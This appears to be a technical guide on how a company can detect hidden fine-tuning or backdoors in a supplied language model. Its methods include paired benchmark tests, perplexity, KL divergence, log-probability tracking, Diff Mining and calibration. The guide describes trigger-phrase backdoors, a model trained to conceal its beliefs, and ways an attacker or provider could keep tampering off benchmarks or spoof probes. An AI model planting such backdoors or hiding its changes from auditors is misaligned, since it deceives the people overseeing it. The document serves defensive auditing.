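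They measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digit task and plotted it against the loss of accuracy on clothing. Whichever training method they had used, the results fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96 per cent of the variation (an R² of 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71. Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 for the size of the weight change and about 0.5 for the change in activations.

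Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to keep the model close to where it started. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the trainer supplies, which may be far from the model's own. When Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct labels that lay closest to a network's original predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on how far training moves the model from its original predictions than on the training method.

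An attacker can therefore make a change that achieves a major goal but has little effect on the benchmark profile. One way is to use reinforcement learning. Another is to mix ordinary prompts, with the base model's own answers, into the training data, which trains the model to keep its ordinary behaviour. Cho and colleagues tested this mixing for innocent purposes. Training a model on the Chinese opinion task alone lowered its average score on four unrelated benchmarks by 4.3 points. When they added questions and answers that the original model had generated, the average rose by 1.1 points instead, and the model learned the new task just as well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also recommends replaying such data to fine-tune quickly without much forgetting.

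The company cannot use this finding directly to detect hidden fine-tuning, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task, and the company doesn't know what a hidden task would be.

### What later work adds

Several studies published in 2026 support the main finding. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and again found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. They traced the advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Some reinforcement learning methods also penalize the model for moving away from the original, but removing this penalty usually made little difference. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when safety-trained models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew,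 although larger models lost less.

Other studies found a less consistent relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* reports a positive correlation after training on the news passages, but mostly a negative one after training on biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six models, so both are weak evidence. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. But they studied a single base model and measured the divergence on the old tasks, so their result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

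Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that take images and text as input on a series of recent, difficult tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found severe forgetting even with reinforcement learning. In their view, earlier studies relied on narrow tasks or on old benchmarks that might have been in the models' pretraining data. They argue that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar.

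Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models from before and after training that developers had carried out. They found similar forgetting from both methods when the training aimed to improve reasoning. Losses were mostly low to moderate. An examiner therefore can't infer the training method from the pattern of losses, or count on either method to cause a large loss.

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound that the company can use, because it depends on KL divergence measured on the old task:

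change in expected score ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

Here B is the range of possible marks, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and KL is the average divergence per token. For multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, B and H are both 1. If the average divergence on a benchmark's prompts is 0.0002, the expected score can have changed by at most √0.0001, or one percentage point. The bound applies when the program samples answers from the model's probabilities. It covers only the kind of prompts on which the company measured the divergence, so it doesn't limit what the model does when a trigger appears.

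### Testing whether a drop is real

Suppose the company uses a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the base model gets 800 right and the suspect 790. The scores alone don't show whether the drop is due to chance. The company needs to count the items that only the base model got right (lost items) and those that only the suspect got right (gained items). The table shows two ways the same drop could arise.

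| | Lost | Gained | Marks changed | Net change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 35 | 25 | 60 | −10 | 0.25 |
| Case B | 12 | 2 | 14 | −10 | 0.013 |

The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test ignores items on which the two models got the same mark. If the suspect and the base model are equally good, each changed mark is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In case A, 35 of the 60 changed marks were losses and 25 were gains. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the drop could easily be noise.

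In case B there are 14 tosses, with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences. Of these, 91 contain 12 losses, 14 contain 13 and one contains 14, for a total of 106. Including equally lopsided gains doubles the total to 212, which gives a probability of 212 / 16,384, or about 0.013. The company should count both directions because an unexplained improvement would interest it too. Kübler and colleagues count only losses because they want to know whether compression has damaged a model.

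A test that treats the two scores as independent would miss the drop in both cases, because it would put the standard error of the difference at about 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice the observed gap. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which affects both models equally when they answer the same ones.

The number of changed marks is a separate clue. In case B, marks changed on 1.4 per cent of the items, about what Kübler and colleagues saw when they ran the same model twice, so only the lopsided split is suspicious. In case A, marks changed on 6 per cent, more than they saw when they changed the hardware and software. The suspect model in case A may therefore differ from the base model even though it is not clearly worse. But harmless compression can also change this many marks. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B had different marks on 8.7 per cent of items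 without any loss of accuracy.

More items make smaller drops detectable. On 20,282 items, Kübler and colleagues flagged a loss of 0.3 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter model. The result was borderline, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.076 depending on how they combined the benchmarks.

The test also assumes that the items are independent. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that scores on different questions became correlated when a whole run shared one random seed or one set of worked examples. Across 24 models, Ali also found correlations caused by a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small model. If a fine-tune makes a model slightly more likely to answer "A", many scores can change together without any change in knowledge. The company can guard against such correlations by drawing a new seed for each item and repeating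 the questions with the options in a different order.

### Equal totals with different answers

A model's benchmark score can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56 per cent of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61 per cent went from wrong to right. A company comparing only the scores would have seen a rise of 0.05 points, although the result had changed on about one item in 14.

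Reinforcement learning can hide losses in the same way. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) took the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained a fresh copy of the model on them in their original order. In one coding experiment, the average score rose by 29.4 points. It would have risen by 41.8 points if the model had kept its best performance on every prompt.

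Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that failed to repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many to expect on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest among k options, the expected share of items lost through guessing alone is

(1 − a) (1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a and b are its accuracy before and after training. The same formula gives the share gained. With 80 and 79 per cent accuracy and four options, guessing would account for about 14 losses and 14 gains per 1,000 items. But the formula assumes that the second guess is independent of the first. Two closely related models that always choose their most probable answer will often make the same guess, so the correction can be too large. In case B above, it predicts 28 changed marks where only 14 occurred.

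Running the base model repeatedly gives a more direct check. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. They suggest removing these questions to save time, because compression rarely affects them, but an examiner looking for tampering has a reason to keep them. If the base model answers a question correctly all ten times and the suspect repeatedly gets it wrong, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The company could then look more closely at any subject with a group of such questions.

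### Too many tests

Adding benchmarks increases the chance of noticing a real change, but also the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the company tests 20 independent benchmarks and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a warning. For an unchanged model, each test has a 95 per cent chance of staying quiet, so the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The Holm–Bonferroni method, used earlier for the provenance tests, also works here. With 20 benchmarks, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. If Case B's p-value of 0.013 were the smallest of the 20, it would no longer count as a finding.

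This correction can miss a small loss spread over many benchmarks. Suppose each of five benchmarks has 20 lost items and 12 gained ones. Each has a p-value of about 0.22, so none is significant alone. Adding up the counts gives 100 losses and 60 gains, and the p-value falls to about 0.002. Kübler and colleagues recommend pooling the counts this way when a change may affect everything a little. If it may affect only one skill, they compare the largest drop with the largest drops that chance produces in simulations. They also use Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between these two approaches.

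The company should choose its benchmarks and its test before it sees the suspect's results. Otherwise it could try several combinations and report the one that looks worst for the supplier.

### Shared wrong answers

The item marks can also help the company check that it has the right base model, if it has recorded which wrong option each model chose. The Stemma test compares models by their wrong answers to carefully chosen questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers follow systematic patterns, and grouped the models by the similarities.

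Ordinary benchmark errors give a weaker signal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average (random choices among three wrong options would agree a third of the time). Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time.

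In case B, the base model and the suspect both fail on 198 questions. An average pair of models would give the same wrong answer on about 119 of them, and a pair as close as the two Llama models would do so on about 192. A count near 119 would cast serious doubt on the supplier's account of where the model came from.

A high count is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them on different designs. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The agreement might reflect an undisclosed connection, but it does not prove one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models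 and found that an estimate of ancestry based on their text did not help to predict shared errors after accounting for another measure of similarity. The company making the comparison therefore needs unrelated models of similar accuracy as controls.

### How poisoned models score

Researchers who design backdoors often publish benchmark scores, because an attack that made the model noticeably worse would attract suspicion. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The model accepted wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase was present, while its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stayed at about 88 per cent.

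Larger tests have given similar results. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the data someone later uses to fine-tune the model. Models with this backdoor showed no loss on MMLU and a slight improvement on a test of instruction following. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), Llama models with backdoors scored roughly the same as clean ones on MMLU and two other benchmarks.

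The best comparisons include a clean model with otherwise identical training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned models of three sizes with one clean model of each size, and found that their capabilities matched at every stage of training. But one clean model per size gives little idea of how much scores vary between clean models.

An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that a model is undamaged if the clean model already scored near chance. *Winter Soldier* (2025) lists six benchmark scores for clean and poisoned models at three sizes, with small differences in both directions. On MMLU, all the models scored between 23.9 and 25.9 per cent, and guessing among four options would give 25. Models that don't know the answers can't forget them, so the MMLU scores could not have revealed any damage. The results on easier benchmarks, where the models scored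 well above chance, are better evidence.

A backdoor can also lower a benchmark score. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The model passed 85.3 per cent of the tests after a clean fine-tune and 82.0 per cent after a fine-tune that planted a backdoor. On 1,000 items, a gap of that size would be about twice its standard error, even without pairing the items. The company could measure such a gap only if it had made a clean fine-tune as a control, because a comparison with the base model would mix the effect of the backdoor with the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

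These studies show that a poisoned model can keep its benchmark scores, but not how often this happens in practice. Researchers have little reason to publish an attack that ruins the model, but a careless attacker may well distribute a ruined model. Most published comparisons also use total scores, so they don't show whether a paired test on individual items would have found a difference.

### What the company can conclude

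If the suspect model's scores differ from the base model's by more than repeated runs can explain, and the settings match, the company has good evidence that the model itself has changed. The company in the running case already knew that, but the comparison becomes useful when it includes several clean controls, which are copies of the base model fine-tuned only on customer emails. If every control loses one to three points in mathematics and the suspect loses nine, the company has reason to ask the supplier what else went into the training. The gap does not establish tampering, because the supplier might have used a higher learning rate or compressed the model.

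Benchmark scores that match the base model's are only weak evidence that there was no undisclosed fine-tuning. They make careless or extensive retraining less likely, but a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase won't affect scores on any benchmark that doesn't contain the phrase. A broader trigger may also go unnoticed. Suppose the model was trained to give wrong answers about one company's products, and 14 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU touch on them. Even if the base model answered all 14 correctly and the retrained model got them all wrong, the score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. An attacker whose retraining caused a visible drop could also try to train the lost abilities back before releasing the model.

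## Comparing perplexity and token probabilities

Fine-tuning can shift many token probabilities without changing any benchmark score, so the company also compares the probabilities directly. It gives both models the same text and records the probability each assigns to every token.

### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses these records into one number per model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

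Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural log probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22 nats, with an average of −0.77, so the perplexity is exp(0.77), or about 2.15. A model that picked each token at random from 2.15 equally likely candidates would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity means that the model gave the text a higher probability per token, and the minimum is 1.

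Perplexity depends on the number of tokens, so it is useless for comparing models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models give a text the same total log probability, −300 nats. If one tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens, that model's perplexity is exp(3), about 20. If the other splits it into 150, the perplexity is exp(2), about 7.4, although both models predicted the text equally well. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with 50 small models across ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The models with smaller vocabularies, which cut text into more pieces, had lower perplexity in every language.

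The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The result, in bits per byte, is fairer but still not neutral, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They considered untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, 1/V. For such a model,

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

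A larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens but requires more bits for each one, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, models that had learned nothing scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, both with vocabularies of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the tokenizer, so the company can usually compare perplexities directly. It should first check that both tokenizers turn the test text into the same sequence of tokens. If they don't, the supplier has made some other change that needs explaining.

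### Which texts to score

The company should score several kinds of text separately. The suspect model's perplexity ought to be lower than the base model's on customer emails, because the supplier says it trained on such emails. It will probably be a little higher on ordinary web text, since fine-tuning tends to weaken old abilities. If perplexity is also lower on computer code or medical notes, the training data may have included material that the supplier did not mention.

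Texts that the suspect model writes itself are also worth scoring. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, used this approach to study reinforcement learning. It compared the trained and base models' probabilities at every token of the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. Because the trained models generated these answers, the text included the points where they departed from the base models, which text from another source might never have reached. The trained and base models differed most near the beginning of an answer, so the company should include the opening words of each reply.

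### KL divergence per token

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. KL divergence, introduced earlier for a single set of predictions, covers the whole vocabulary. The company can average it over the n positions in a text:

average KL = (1/n) Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) log [Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)]

Here Pₜ(x) is the base model's probability for token x at position t, and Qₜ(x) is the suspect's.

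Suppose the next word in the text is "the", and both models give it a probability of 0.5. The base model gives "a" 0.4 and the brand name "Acme" 0.1, while the suspect gives "a" 0.1 and "Acme" 0.4. This position contributes equally to both perplexities, so comparing them does not reveal the change. The KL divergence is 0.4 × log 4 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.42, which is large for a single position.

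This calculation requires every token's probability, but a hosted model usually returns only a few. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports a workaround that keeps only the ten tokens with the highest scores in the fine-tuned model and rescales their probabilities. The calculation then omits the base model's most probable token if fine-tuning has moved it out of those ten.

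Shortened lists can also make KL divergence infinite, because a missing token is given a probability of zero. Partly for this reason, the Qwen team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and in the example above it is about 0.10. This limit stops a few extreme positions from dominating an average. An examiner looking for tampering may be most interested in those positions, so a company with the full probabilities has good reason to keep the KL values too.

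### How an average hides a small change

Suppose the company scores 10,000 tokens, and a hidden fine-tune has lowered the log probability of 20 of them by 5 nats each and left the others alone. Each of the 20 is now about 148 (e⁵) times less probable. The total log probability falls by 20 × 5 = 100 nats, but the average falls by only 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 nats. Perplexity rises by a factor of exp(0.01), or about 1 per cent, for example from 8.00 to 8.08. A harmless fine-tune on emails could easily cause a larger rise.

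Examiners therefore look at the distribution of the differences as well as their mean. The usual summaries of that distribution may still be too coarse. In this example the altered tokens make up 0.2 per cent of the text, so even the 99th percentile of the differences is zero. The company needs to sort the tokens by the size of the difference and read the passages around the largest ones. If all 20 came just after the name of a competitor's product, the company would have a specific behaviour to test.

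Reinforcement learning often produces a few large differences among many tiny ones, so this pattern is not suspicious in itself. In the Qwen team's study, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions after one training method and at more than 98 per cent after another. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

The few changed positions had a large effect on the answers. When the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as the base model wrote, it recovered the trained model's gains in accuracy. Two models can therefore behave differently even when their average divergence is low. The company should compare the pattern of changed positions with the pattern in its clean controls.

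### Why identical requests give different values

Small differences mean little until the company knows how much the probabilities vary when the model hasn't changed. The rounding that changed some benchmark marks also affects the probabilities, and it depends partly on other people's requests. A busy server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software may divide the arithmetic differently for a batch of four than for a batch of sixteen. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user can get different results even when each calculation is repeatable for a given batch size, because the user doesn't control the batch. Willison quotes a post in which the company Thinking Machines Lab names varying server load as the primary cause of these differences.

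Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect by running the same prompts 50 times alongside other prompts on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, but roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The largest variations were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

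This happens because of how a model computes probabilities. It first gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fu and colleagues found that the logits of likely and unlikely tokens fluctuated by similar amounts. If a token has probability p and its logit rises by a small amount d, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.1, the probability rises by about 0.025 for a token at 0.5, but only about 0.001 for one at 0.99.

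When a token's logit rises by a small amount d, its log probability rises by about (1 − p)d, where p is the token's probability. If d is 0.1, the log probability of a very unlikely token rises by nearly 0.1. An examiner who works with log probabilities will therefore see noise in rare tokens whose probabilities have hardly changed.

The number format also affects how much the probabilities vary between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares two 16-bit formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B with varying batch sizes, the probability of the top token had an average standard deviation of 0.0054 in BF16 and 0.0006 in FP16. The company can reduce this noise by running both models with a fixed batch size and a more precise format. A customer who reaches a model over the internet has to average it out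 over repeated queries instead.

### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that API customers can use to compare two sets of responses, either from two services or from the same service on different days. Each request contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Services that provide log probabilities usually return them for 5 to 20 candidates.

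The examiner repeats the request, for example ten times for each set. The list of candidates may vary slightly between requests. If a token is missing from one list, the examiner gives it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability within each set and calculate the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

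Here m is the number of different tokens that appeared, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two sets. If three tokens average −1.20, −2.05 and −3.10 in one set and −1.26, −2.01 and −3.25 in the other, the absolute differences are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.15, and S is about 0.083.

A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than noise would produce. If nothing has changed, the two sets of responses are interchangeable. The examiner pools all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. The examiner repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the original. If only four splits reach 0.083, the p-value is 0.004, and noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

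The test can work even though the letter "x" is unrelated to what the model learned in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning typically alters weights that the model uses for every prompt. Longer prompts hardly helped. The longest of the 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues tried had 33 tokens, and its AUC was only about one percentage point higher than that of "x".

### How small a change the test can detect

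To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in total. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, and either adjusted all the weights or used LoRA. The training examples were real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resembled what the models already wrote, which would make the fine-tuning hard to detect. In other versions, they set a fraction of the weights to zero or added random noise to the weights. They also ran the test prompts alongside unrelated ones to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

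The table compares log probability tracking with two other methods. The costs are for one test an hour for a year, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| What the test compares | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

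The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so their difference in AUC is not conclusive. These overall figures also include badly damaged models that almost any test would catch. Log probabilities had a clearer advantage when the changes were small. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change as detectable if the AUC was at least 0.9. By that standard, log probability tracking could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. The smallest detectable removal was one weight in 16 for the MMLU test and half the weights for the text comparison. Log probability tracking also detected full fine-tuning after a single step on a single example.

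All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the training used a learning rate of one millionth and changed only the attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another). LoRA usually starts with one of its two thin matrices set to zero, so the model is unchanged at first. At such a low rate, it then moves away from the original very slowly. Someone who wanted to plant a working backdoor would probably use a much higher rate and cause a larger change, but TinyChange contains no backdoors, so its results can't confirm this.

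Some of the same researchers later extended the benchmark to nine models and even smaller changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that log probability tracking again detected fine-tuning very well, although a new method that uses only text did almost as well.

In all these experiments, the unchanged models were exact copies of the original, so the results are most useful to a customer whose supplier promises an unmodified model. In our running case, the company would have to compare the suspect model's S with the S values of its clean controls.

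### Monitoring live services

Chauvin and colleagues also used log probability tracking on 189 live endpoints (the online addresses through which programs reach hosted models) from ten providers. They sent requests every hour for more than four months and compared each set of 24 responses with the next. Since they could not know when a provider had changed something, they set a strict threshold, raising an alarm only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this threshold would miss many of the tiny changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

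They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. All but three involved open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the published files don't change. They asked four of the providers about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

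The alarms do not identify a cause, because many changes can alter first-token probabilities. A provider might have fine-tuned the model, compressed it to save money, moved it to other hardware or edited the system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message). Some of these changes are harmless, but an edited system prompt can be serious even though the weights stay the same. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the modifications and a bad update for the other.

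A test can show when a model's answers changed, and an outside record can sometimes explain why. In the later study, Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes at eight endpoints over 23 days. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog: it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Providers can also obstruct this kind of monitoring by not returning log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the first study could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. A dishonest provider could instead recognise the prompt "x" and send back stored values from the old model. An examiner can make this harder by choosing a different short prompt and keeping it secret.

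### Finding the words that became more likely

An examiner with complete probabilities can also look for hints about the subject of the hidden training. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens by how consistently fine-tuning made them more likely. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher probability than before, even in text about something else.

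Perplexity and KL divergence would almost certainly miss a large relative increase in the probability of an unlikely word. Suppose the probability of "cake" in a sentence about taxes rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. "Cake" will almost never be the next word in the text, so perplexity hardly changes, and the KL divergence at that position is only about 0.0001. But its log probability has risen by log 100, or 4.6 nats. Diff Mining looks for such increases without weighting them by how likely the word is.

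The examiner runs both models on a collection of ordinary texts and calculates, for each token v at each position,

Δ(v) = (suspect's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v)

At every position, the examiner lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The result is the 100 tokens that appear in the most lists. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. Tokens that rise in thousands of unrelated contexts will therefore rank well above those that jump once by chance. The method requires both models to use the same tokenizer. It also requires scores for the whole vocabulary, so the 20 log probabilities that a hosted service might return are not enough.

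The hardest published test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what gets high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade other models' answers during training. They had then trained it to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

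Kocher and colleagues could recognise these matches because they had the list of beliefs. Some matches were also very loose. For example, they linked the token "math" to a belief that reward models prefer answers reassuring the user that mathematics can be difficult, which nobody could have guessed from the token alone. The method therefore gives the examiner subjects to investigate, but the examiner still has to find out what the model does with them.

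The choice of texts affects which subjects appear. Ordinary English web text did not reveal a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, but colour words appeared in the list when the texts were Spanish or multilingual. School mathematics problems revealed another belief, about writing probabilities as odds. The company should therefore run the method on several collections of text, including its own customer emails.

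Fine-tuning on several subjects can produce a confusing mixture of words. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, it produced one group of baking words and another of coding terms. A further group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Such a group reflects the format of the training data and is not evidence of a harmful behaviour.

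In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested Diff Mining on five backdoors they had planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tried, though it could fail when they trained a backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text. They measured success by how high a word associated with the backdoor ranked in the resulting list, but an examiner who doesn't know that word has to pick it out of the list.

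Clean controls make this easier. Fine-tuning on customer emails should raise the probabilities of words such as "refund" and "delivery" in both the controls and the suspect model, so the company can ignore them. If "kernel" ranks high only for the suspect, the company should ask the supplier why and test the model with prompts about operating systems.

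## Comparing calibration

Token probabilities also show how confident a model is in its answers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 70 per cent confident, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning often makes a model more confident without making it more accurate. Two models with the same benchmark scores can therefore differ in calibration.

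### Measuring confidence and calibration

On a multiple-choice question, the examiner can read the model's confidence from its token probabilities. Suppose the letters A to D get 0.45, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.5 goes to words such as "The". The examiner rescales the four numbers to add up to one, which gives a confidence of 0.90 in A. For longer answers, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens.

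An examiner who sees only text can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model has learned to write that percentage like any other text, so the percentage may not match the token probabilities.

To check calibration, the examiner sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

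ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. In the following example, a model gives the same 200 answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Answers | Right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90% | 0.10 | 97% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 | 75% | 0.15 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.16 afterwards. The model gets 140 answers right both times, so its benchmark score doesn't change.

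The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this example it rises from 0.205 to 0.226. The score also depends on accuracy, so a change in it does not by itself show that calibration has changed.

### Why training changes confidence

Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models because it penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model is 70 per cent confident in its answers to two-choice questions but right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its average training error from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that such easily corrected miscalibration is unlikely to remain after pretraining. In their experiments, nearly all the pretrained models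 were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has no such penalty. Suppose answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and the model chooses A with probability p. Its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, its accuracy improved, but its overconfidence grew, with average confidence on competition problems rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

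Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much more overconfident than the pretrained version or the one with only supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same error measure as pretraining, but it can still harm calibration. One reason is that the training data often contain things the model already knows. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on six mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Calibration was worst when all the questions were familiar. Accuracy then stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unfamiliar questions the two rose together.

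Removing a quarter of the familiar questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another, so it was not a reliable remedy. In our case, the company's base model could probably already write a competent reply to most customer emails, so an honest fine-tune on those emails might well make the model overconfident.

### How large the changes are

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the ECE of six models on MMLU before and after their developers instruction-tuned them. It tested each tuned model both with the plain prompt used for the pretrained version and with its own chat template.

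| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
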